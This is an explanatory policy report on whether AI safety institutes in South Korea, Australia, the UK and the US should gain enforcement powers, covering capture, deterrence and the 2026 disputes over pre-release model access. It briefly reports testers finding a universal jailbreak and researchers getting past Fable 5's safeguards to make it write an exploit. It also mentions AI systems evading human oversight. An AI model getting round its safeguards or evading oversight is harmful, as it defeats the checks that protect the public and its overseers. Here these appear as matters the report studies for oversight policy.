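# Should AI Safety Institutes Have Enforcement Powers? Evidence from Securities, Telecom and Drug Regulators

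## What AI safety institutes do, and the powers a law can give them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so it deals mostly with the few companies that train them. Most institutes can examine what a developer agrees to show them, publish what they find and advise ministers, but they cannot make a developer do anything. It is now up to legislatures to decide whether they should have that power. Much of the evidence comes from regulators that have supervised securities firms, telephone companies and drug makers for decades.

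The UK set up the first AI safety institute. Its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together and counts seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024, including Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with experts from nine countries and the EU.

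AI safety institutes mainly run evaluations, in which they give a model many tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They usually test its ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, its ability to act without supervision, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. Institutes also do research, draft standards and share findings with each other.

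The early institutes were deliberately set up without regulatory powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body that "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and does not give models a pass or fail in its evaluations. Araujo and colleagues argue that a small body of experts without such powers can hire researchers, move quickly, and avoid the political fights that come with regulating a rich industry. The drawback, which the UK paper concedes, is that the institute's work depends on access to frontier models, and that access depends on the companies.

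### The powers, from weakest to strongest

A legislature that wants to go further has several powers to choose from, which can be ordered roughly by how far each one reaches into a company's decisions.

The weakest power is the power to publish findings. It places no duty on anyone, but it can still hurt a company, since a customer, an insurer or another ministry may act on a bad result. A body that can only publish has to work with products already on sale and whatever developers volunteer. With a right to demand information, it can get internal test results, incident logs and staff testimony, rather than only what the company chooses to show it. These can reveal near misses that the company would rather keep to itself.

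Documents are still the company's own account of its product. The UK government noted in 2023 that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. A right to test a model addresses this problem by letting the body's own staff run the model and compare what it does with what the developer reported. How useful this right is depends on details that a statute would have to settle, such as whether the staff get the model before release, for how long, and with its safeguards on or off.

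With these powers alone, a government body can gather information but can't make a company change anything. Unless a rule forbids it, a developer can legally sell a model that tests show gives real help with building a weapon. The power to make rules lets the body set a standard for every company at once. A corrective order is narrower and quicker. It requires one company to fix, restrict or withdraw one product, so it can stop a harm already under way. But a company that obeys the order immediately keeps whatever it earned before. A fine penalizes the earlier conduct and also gives the company a reason to obey the order.

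Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until the regulator agrees, so the company must supply the proof, and delay costs it money. Every weaker power lets the company sell until the government finds fault, and leaves the government to look for it. Premarket approval also creates the opposite risk, that a slow or mistaken regulator will keep good products off the market. The regulator needs enough expertise to judge every product, while an ordinary enforcer can concentrate on the suspicious ones.

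Real laws don't grant these powers in order. A regulator may have the power to fine but no right to test anything. Testing and fining may also be done by different bodies, as they are in South Korea.

### South Korea and Australia

A statute can give an institute statutory footing and statutory powers, which people often confuse. Statutory footing means that an act of the legislature provides for the body and sets its duties, which makes it harder for a later minister to close it or give it other work. Statutory powers are legal authority over companies, and an institute can have statutory footing without them.

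South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, with eight seconded staff and a plan to reach about thirty. At the opening, its director told reporters, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 of the act gave the institute a legal basis but little else. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, summarises the institute's job as research and analysis of safety risks, plus cooperation. The Korea AI Safety Institute's website lists policy research, risk classification, evaluation and basic research.

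The authority over companies went to the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology). As the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains, it is the minister who can open an investigation and order a company to suspend or correct a violation. Developers of the largest systems must also identify and reduce risks over the system's whole life and send the minister the results, under Article 32. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a critical study by a law professor at Seoul National University, adds that the ministry gave the institute the job of preparing the guideline on AI safety, which is influence over the rules but not the power to make them. Set against the ladder of powers, the division looks like this:

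| Power | Who holds it in South Korea |
|---|---|
| Publish findings | The institute |
| Demand information | The minister |
| Test a model | The institute, but with no right to receive a model before release |
| Make rules | The minister, within limits set by presidential decree; the institute prepares the safety guideline |
| Issue corrective orders | The minister |
| Fine | The ministry, up to 30 million won |
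| Approve before release | Nobody |

By August 2026 the Korean institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, and the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving one early, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The institute's basis in law had not given it access to unreleased models, whereas the UK institute, which has no statute behind it, tested an OpenAI model before launch with the company's consent. This comparison is limited because the British body is older and far larger, with about 130 staff when the Korean one opened with eight, and size and reputation probably matter a good deal when a developer decides whom to give access.

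Australia chose to make its AI Safety Institute advisory. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and came out of the government's National AI Plan. It analyses and tests new models, collaborates with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, and works with other countries' institutes to test, for example, whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. It does not describe itself as having any powers over companies. Australia relies on largely technology-neutral laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and discrimination, and the institute's role is to give the regulators that apply those laws the technical knowledge they lack. An adverse finding could therefore lead to enforcement, but only where an existing law covers the harm and the responsible regulator decides to act. A model that gives dangerous help with biology might well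 not be covered by any of those laws.

### Capture

Four tests can be used to compare bodies as different as an AI safety institute and a drug regulator: whether industry has captured the body, whether its staff understand the product, whether courts uphold its decisions, and whether companies believe it will enforce its rules.

A regulator is captured when its decisions are steered towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas the older view was that regulation protected the public but sometimes went wrong. The state can help firms in ways they cannot help themselves, by paying them subsidies, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitutes and fixing prices. A few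 firms share the gains, so each has good reason to organise and to reward politicians with money and votes. The cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to organise against it. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which mattered a great deal to the railways.

Stigler's theory implies that an institute with no powers is hardly worth capturing, because it has no favors to give industry. The temptation grows as the institute gains powers, and it is greatest at premarket approval, where an established company might welcome a costly procedure that a newcomer cannot afford. But institutes without powers need developers' goodwill to do their job, a weakness that Stigler's account does not cover. Araujo and colleagues report the worry that this closeness to developers could soften oversight, and that a friendly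 voluntary arrangement could reduce support for binding rules. They suggest that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, which protects the institute but does not settle who would regulate.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars had become too ready to diagnose it whenever a regulator did something industry liked. They proposed a stricter standard, under which anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required and defend that account, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. By this standard, a regulator that makes a pro-industry decision through its own honest judgement or through incompetence has not been captured.

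Carpenter and Moss also separated strong capture from weak. In strong capture, the industry's influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new agency and policy. In weak capture, the influence makes regulation worse than it should be, but the public still gains from the regulation. Abolishing the agency, the usual remedy for strong capture, would make things worse if the capture is only weak.

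The recent history of the Korean act is a useful test of Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. A trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others sent the government recommendations on the law in 2021 and on the draft rules in 2025, including one against compulsory outside certification. Park recounts that the ministry used its rule-making to narrow the act's scope and exclude businesses that merely use AI systems. Many companies liked this shift, but Park attributes it mainly to a worldwide turn towards lighter regulation, the government's ambitions for Korean AI and fear of duplicating other laws. The ministry also moved duties from business users onto developers and distributors, which a developers' lobby would be unlikely to seek. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence does not prove capture, though it does not rule it out either.

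### Expertise and litigation

A body passes the test of technical expertise if it can judge a product without taking the company's word for it. That takes equipment, access and staff. Staff are the hardest to get, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the firms that build them, or could. The early UK and US institutes did recruit well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. But gaining expertise can weaken a body's independence. The UK government's founding plan raised the possibility of taking staff on secondment from the companies, which would bring in knowledge quickly but is also a form of the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it oversees.

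Purely advisory bodies mostly avoid litigation because a company has little reason to sue over a recommendation. Once a body can compel companies to act, they can challenge in court whether the legislature granted the power, whether the body followed the right procedure and whether the evidence supports the decision. Even if the regulator wins, a case that takes three years may outlast the commercial life of the model in dispute. A regulator that fears being sued may also pursue only the safest cases or settle for less.

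### When a fine deters

Enforcement credibility is how strongly companies expect the government to find a breach, penalise it and make the penalty stick. The economics of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, gives the idea a simple form. Let *G* be what a company gains from a breach, *F* the size of the fine, and *p* the chance that the regulator imposes the fine and that it survives any appeal. The fine deters only if

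*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer can gain $40 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model a few weeks early. The fine is $100 million, but the regulator has only a 50% chance of noticing the breach, an 80% chance of bringing a case if it notices, and a 50% chance of winning in court. The overall probability of a fine is *p* = 0.2, so the expected fine is $20 million and the breach is profitable. The legislature could raise the fine above $200 million, or it could leave the fine alone and improve the regulator. Better testers might raise the chance of noticing to 90%, which brings the expected fine to $36 million, still less than the developer's gain. If better lawyers then raise the chance of winning to 60%, the expected fine is about $43 million and the breach is no longer profitable. Deterrence therefore depends on the regulator's technical expertise and skill in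 litigation as well as the maximum fine.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so even a regulator that achieved *p* = 1 would deter only breaches worth less than that. Lee judges that the fine would mean little to most medium or large companies. According to DLA Piper, a developer that neglects its Article 32 safety duties is first ordered to correct the problem and is fined only if it disobeys. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it will impose no fines and will investigate only grave cases, such as loss of life.

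The condition is a simplification. It assumes that the company cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, and it leaves out lost reputation, private lawsuits and executives' personal fears, all of which would help to deter breaches. A corrective order can also help by cutting short the gain. A more serious limitation for frontier models is that the formula compares the fine with the company's gain, not with the harm to everyone else, and a company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. If a breach could cause a catastrophe, a penalty afterwards may be useless, which is probably the best argument for powers that operate before release.

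### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the broad base, because most dealings with companies should begin and end there. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it does cooperate. Many companies want to comply, and a regulator that treats them as crooks wastes that goodwill. Others comply only when they must. A regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates when necessary can deal with both without knowing in advance which it faces.

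The pyramid describes how a regulator uses its sanctions, while the ladder describes the powers a legislature can grant. The ladder includes the powers to demand information and to test, which the pyramid omits. A regulator needs these powers to tell real cooperation from pretence. It also needs intermediate powers, because if it can only send a letter or shut a company down, companies know that it will almost never order a shutdown.

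Ayres and Braithwaite's central claim was that persuasion works because regulators can escalate to tougher sanctions. An advisory institute seems to have only persuasion, the base of their pyramid, yet several developers have given institutes early access to their models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate, because companies that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. This fits the theory, but they do not test it directly, and developers may have had other motives, such as free expert testing or a good reputation with ministers. If this explanation is right, a voluntary institute is backed by the threat of legislation, which weakens whenever companies conclude that the legislature will not act.

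## The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' consent

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute still mainly tests frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. Its record is probably the best evidence of what an institute can achieve without statutory powers. In September 2026 the arrangement broke down for a few weeks, after the US government asked two American companies to withhold their new models from the British testers.

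### Staff, money and access to models

The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament from the minister for AI. Its forerunner, the 2023 taskforce, started with £100 million of public money. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

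The institute still pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Part of the attraction is probably the work, since few employers outside the AI companies can give researchers access to unreleased frontier models. If so, an institute that lost its early access would eventually lose some of its staff.

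The institute's access began with a non-binding political agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers accepted that governments should be able to test their next models before release. Each developer decides what to hand over, how long the testers have, and whether they see the model with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year.

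The tests have led developers to change their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute's pre-release evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI said the testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed problems as a result. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its defences after the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

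These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe repairs that a sensible developer would want to make anyway. Fixing a hole in a safeguard is a small burden compared with delaying a launch. Neither company described cancelling or postponing a release because the institute objected, and the institute had no power to require it. The record is therefore good evidence that consent produces useful testing when both sides want the same thing, but much weaker evidence of what happens when they disagree.

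Some of the institute's influence does not depend on early access. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries now have similar bodies, often set up with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to build on this by helping British firms that check AI systems for customers and by doing more research on how to verify developers' claims. They argued for this in November 2026, after the institute's early access had proved less secure than it looked.

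### The loss of access in September and October 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

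A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said US review was the policy for every new frontier model. By this account, the White House wanted to review models first but did not object to British testing itself. But testing before release is useful only if there is still time to act on the results, so a long enough delay would have the same effect as a refusal.

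Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. Stan recounts that the company did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had announced as available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the reports do not establish that it held back any particular model.

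The damage differed between models. Once a model is on sale in Britain, the institute can test it as any customer could. With a model like Opus 5.5, the institute lost the chance to test before launch, when a developer can still fix a flaw before criminals find it, and may also have lost the deeper access that developers sometimes give trusted testers. It could not test Mythos 5.1 at all, because no British organisation could get it.

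The White House changed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep that access. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

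He also confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The reported White House request involved Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google, so his statement doesn't show when those two companies began sharing new models again.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute lost access for 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The actual wait may have been longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico reported it, and a company with permission to share a model still has to deliver it.

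Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. If Anthropic refused the first time for its own reasons, and not because of the White House, that would be a warning about relying on developers' goodwill. However, the earlier model may well have been Mythos 5.1, whose limited release Anthropic was already coordinating with the US government. It isn't clear who made that first decision, so the claim is weak evidence that Anthropic had lost interest in voluntary testing.

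The episode is more worrying if the companies were still willing to have their models tested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments that same month to "pace the frontier", so he was not hostile to public oversight. Voluntary testing turned out to need the agreement of the developer's home government as well as that of the institute and the developer.

### Would a British statute have kept the models coming?

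A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing would probably have helped against a mere request from the White House. Because there was none, Anthropic and OpenAI could legally do what the White House asked. Such a law would have made doing so an offence and given the companies a respectable reason to refuse. It would also have made the request more awkward, since asking a company to break an ally's law is a bigger step than asking it to withhold voluntary cooperation.

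The US government can do more than make requests, though. According to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it had issued a similar order in September, a British duty would have left the companies facing conflicting legal orders. They would very likely have obeyed the American one, because their headquarters and most of their assets are in the United States. Avoiding legal trouble at home would have counted as a gain from breaking British law under the deterrence condition, and few British fines could outweigh that benefit.

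Britain can credibly threaten to withhold access to its own market. A law could forbid a company to sell a frontier model in the UK until the institute had tested it. This would work for models that a company wants to sell in Britain soon, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. A company could also comply by launching later in Britain than in the United States. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK releases were delayed or withheld without any compulsory testing, and requiring tests might well increase the share.

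Whether such a delay matters depends on the risk. If the risk is that a model will harm its British users, a late launch after a proper test is reasonable. But an attacker abroad could use a model on sale only in America to break into a British hospital's computers, so the British need to know what the model can do from the day of its American release, and perhaps earlier. Smith adds that British companies need the newest models quickly for their own cyber defence, and that Britain has no developer of its own that makes general-purpose models to fall back on.

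Diplomacy brought the models back, and it would have been needed with or without a statute. A legal duty might have strengthened the ministers' position in the talks, but it could not have guaranteed the result. The case for compulsory access is stronger when a developer is reluctant for its own reasons, because then no other government is opposing access.

### Two years of promises

British ministers have talked of such a duty since 2024. Labour's manifesto for that year's election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill the following year would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute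 into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government introduced no such bill in 2025. If developers cooperate because of the threat of legislation, the delay should have made them less willing, but they kept sharing models that year.

The government renewed the promise in October 2026, the day after the Telegraph reported the American change of mind. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister, Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them.

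The factory inspectors are a good example, but they are only partly comparable to the institute. The Factory Act of 1833 gave the four inspectors the right to enter mills and the powers to make rules and act as magistrates against offenders. The AI Security Institute has much more expertise than they had, but it has no right of entry. In the announcement that accompanied the speech, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was only advice under the law at the time.

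### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government used a bill already before the House of Lords, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, rather than wait for an AI bill. It extends existing security rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to Westminster Brief, a Lords debate in July covered the main additions: large data centres, firms that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and companies that run IT systems for others. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a fuller report.

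It was unclear whether any of this applied to companies that train AI models. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out. In their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, they asked whether the bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and AI agents.

Other politicians wanted emergency shutdown powers. A clause proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have allowed regulations to give a minister last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, published the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Peers made a similar call in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that call and the reply that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.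 Both proposals deal with harm already under way, so an institute that wants to test models before release would need a different power.

On 12 October the government said it was considering how the bill could address AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight. It specifically mentioned reporting near misses. A week later it tabled its own amendment.

Descriptions of that amendment vary widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation, meaning detailed regulations that ministers make under an act, would follow after consultation with industry. Smith describes a much wider power, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms,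 require developers to test their models, and sanction those that refuse.

Both accounts can be right, because a clause can have a modest purpose and still be drafted broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, meaning one that an essential service depends on. An American developer with such customers in Britain could therefore be covered without having an office there.

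This route has a weakness that bears on what happened in September. A developer becomes a critical supplier because an essential service already uses its product, and essential services don't use unreleased models. A company covered because of its current model might also have to give access to its next one. If not, the power would start at about the point where the institute's voluntary testing ends. It would still be useful for investigating accidents, but it would be a poor substitute for access before release.

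It is also uncertain who would carry out inspections and impose sanctions. Smith writes of the government inspecting and of politicians applying sanctions, which suggests that ministers would hold the powers. The institute has the staff to run the tests, and the regulations could either let it impose penalties as well or leave them to another body.

Smith's main complaint is that Parliament had too little opportunity to examine the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage at which either House could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. She was slightly too pessimistic, because the Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, but MPs at that stage have much less time than a committee that goes through a bill line by line. The clause's reliance on secondary legislation strengthens her complaint, because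 Parliament can usually accept or reject such regulations but can't amend them. However, AI changes quickly, and an act that fixed every testing requirement in 2026 might be out of date by 2028. Narrower limits on whom the clause covers and what sanctions it allows would have answered much of the objection while still leaving technical details to regulations.

The bill was not yet law in early December. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected Lords amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98 on 24 November, but nothing in the record of the vote connects that amendment with AI. Both Houses have to agree on the same text before a bill can pass, and the Lords were due to return to this one on 7 December. Until then the amendment gave nobody any power over a model developer.

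### The Commons committee's alternative

On 18 November a committee of MPs from three parties proposed going much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work and attributes it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. It then names three things that cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The events of September had just shown that access was not guaranteed. The third may be the most important, because even with perfect access the institute could not stop a release.

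The committee identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Several of them correspond closely to steps on the ladder of powers, and they look rather different from the government's amendment:

| Power | The institute now | The October amendment, as Smith describes it | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | Inspection of AI companies | No compulsory incident reporting |
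| Test a model | With the developer's consent | Testing of platforms, and orders to developers to run tests | No legal right of access to models |
| Order a change | No | Not among the powers she lists | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Penalise | No | Sanctions for refusing | Inadequate liability and redress |
| Require proof before release | No | Not among the powers she lists | No safety evidence before release |

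The power to restrict or halt deployment would address the committee's concern about disagreements over safety, provided its holder can act before the model has spread. That is hard with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and no order can recall the copies. The committee treats such releases as a separate gap and wants stronger safeguards for any release that cannot be undone. It also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, which a ban on sales would not cover.

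The committee wants the government to decide which risks society accepts, answering to Parliament and drawing on advice from research institutions. Unelected testers would then not make the decision to stop a model. But the decision would be exposed to lobbying and to pressure from other governments, just when a minister might most want to avoid a quarrel with Washington. A statute could reduce that danger by requiring the minister to publish the institute's findings and explain any departure from them.

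The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. It therefore wants an international convention on AI safety as well as new domestic laws, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure the convention. A convention would take far longer than a domestic act and might never be agreed, but it is the committee's only proposal that could bind the US government, which was the obstacle in September, as well as the companies.

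The report does not bind ministers. By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, so an answer is due by mid-January 2027.

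## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and White House requests

The American counterpart of the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory basis and no power over companies. In 2026 the US government had a good deal of influence over which models companies released and to whom, but almost all of it came from the White House, the commerce secretary and the security agencies rather than the center. They mostly made requests, and once used a legal power that Congress wrote for exports.

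### From safety institute to center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department, not the institute, held this power to demand information. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

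A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the reporting duty. The institute's first director left in February. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the institute's name and rewrote its duties. The center would still test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Lutnick could make these changes by announcement because Congress had never set the institute's duties.

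The testing seems to have survived. Anthropic's June 2026 post *Redeploying Fable 5* describes nearly two years of work with the government on testing before release, which would span both administrations. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department has since added more developers, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) covers the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The voluntary part of Biden's policy therefore continued under another name after the compulsory part disappeared overnight. This is some evidence that voluntary arrangements can outlast a change of government, but perhaps only when the new government finds the work useful.

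The center has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), whereas the British taskforce started with £100 million. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that it has the resources to examine every model that might await review. They cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who counted six model releases in a recent three-month period.

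### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By spring 2026 the best models could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public. The White House drafted an order on voluntary review of models before release and invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, had phoned the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that Sacks relayed an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up.

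Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the main change was to cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days in the May draft to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

This is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the Korean case, because the call came just before the cancellation and the new text moved towards what companies had asked for. It still does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which would require showing that 90 days served the public better than 30. That is not obvious, because the same models help defenders repair their systems. Trump also told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, so he might have shortened the period without any prompting.

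The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to design a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures what AI models can do in cyberattacks and includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and choose those partners with the government. The public may wait considerably longer, since the partners get the model early.

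The order spreads the work over several agencies:

| Agency | Role under the June order |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps design both; leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps design both; advises the NSA on which models are covered |
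| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the design and on which models are covered |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the design |

The order does not name the center. The center continues to test models under its own agreements, but it has no stated part in deciding which ones need review. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was ordinary at hacking would not meet the definition, although the center could test it under those agreements.

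The order adds no power beyond voluntary testing. Under section 3, it cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline testing, and those that accept it can release their models whatever the testers find. However, section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one such authority ten days later.

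### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

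The letter was formally an export control, but it worked like a corrective order because it took a product off the market three days after launch. The government had seen a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tried reproduced the exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, also notes that models with this ability had been on public sale since October 2025.

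The center played a surprisingly small role. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and a repaired version in June and found them extraordinarily strong. But S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, testified that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to. Someone may have consulted the center informally, since it belongs to the same department, but no rule required it. The center's experts and the officials with the power to impose controls could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

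Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the rest, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These commitments go beyond the requests in the June order. They are still voluntary, but Anthropic had strong reasons to make them because the government had just shut down its main product for over two weeks.

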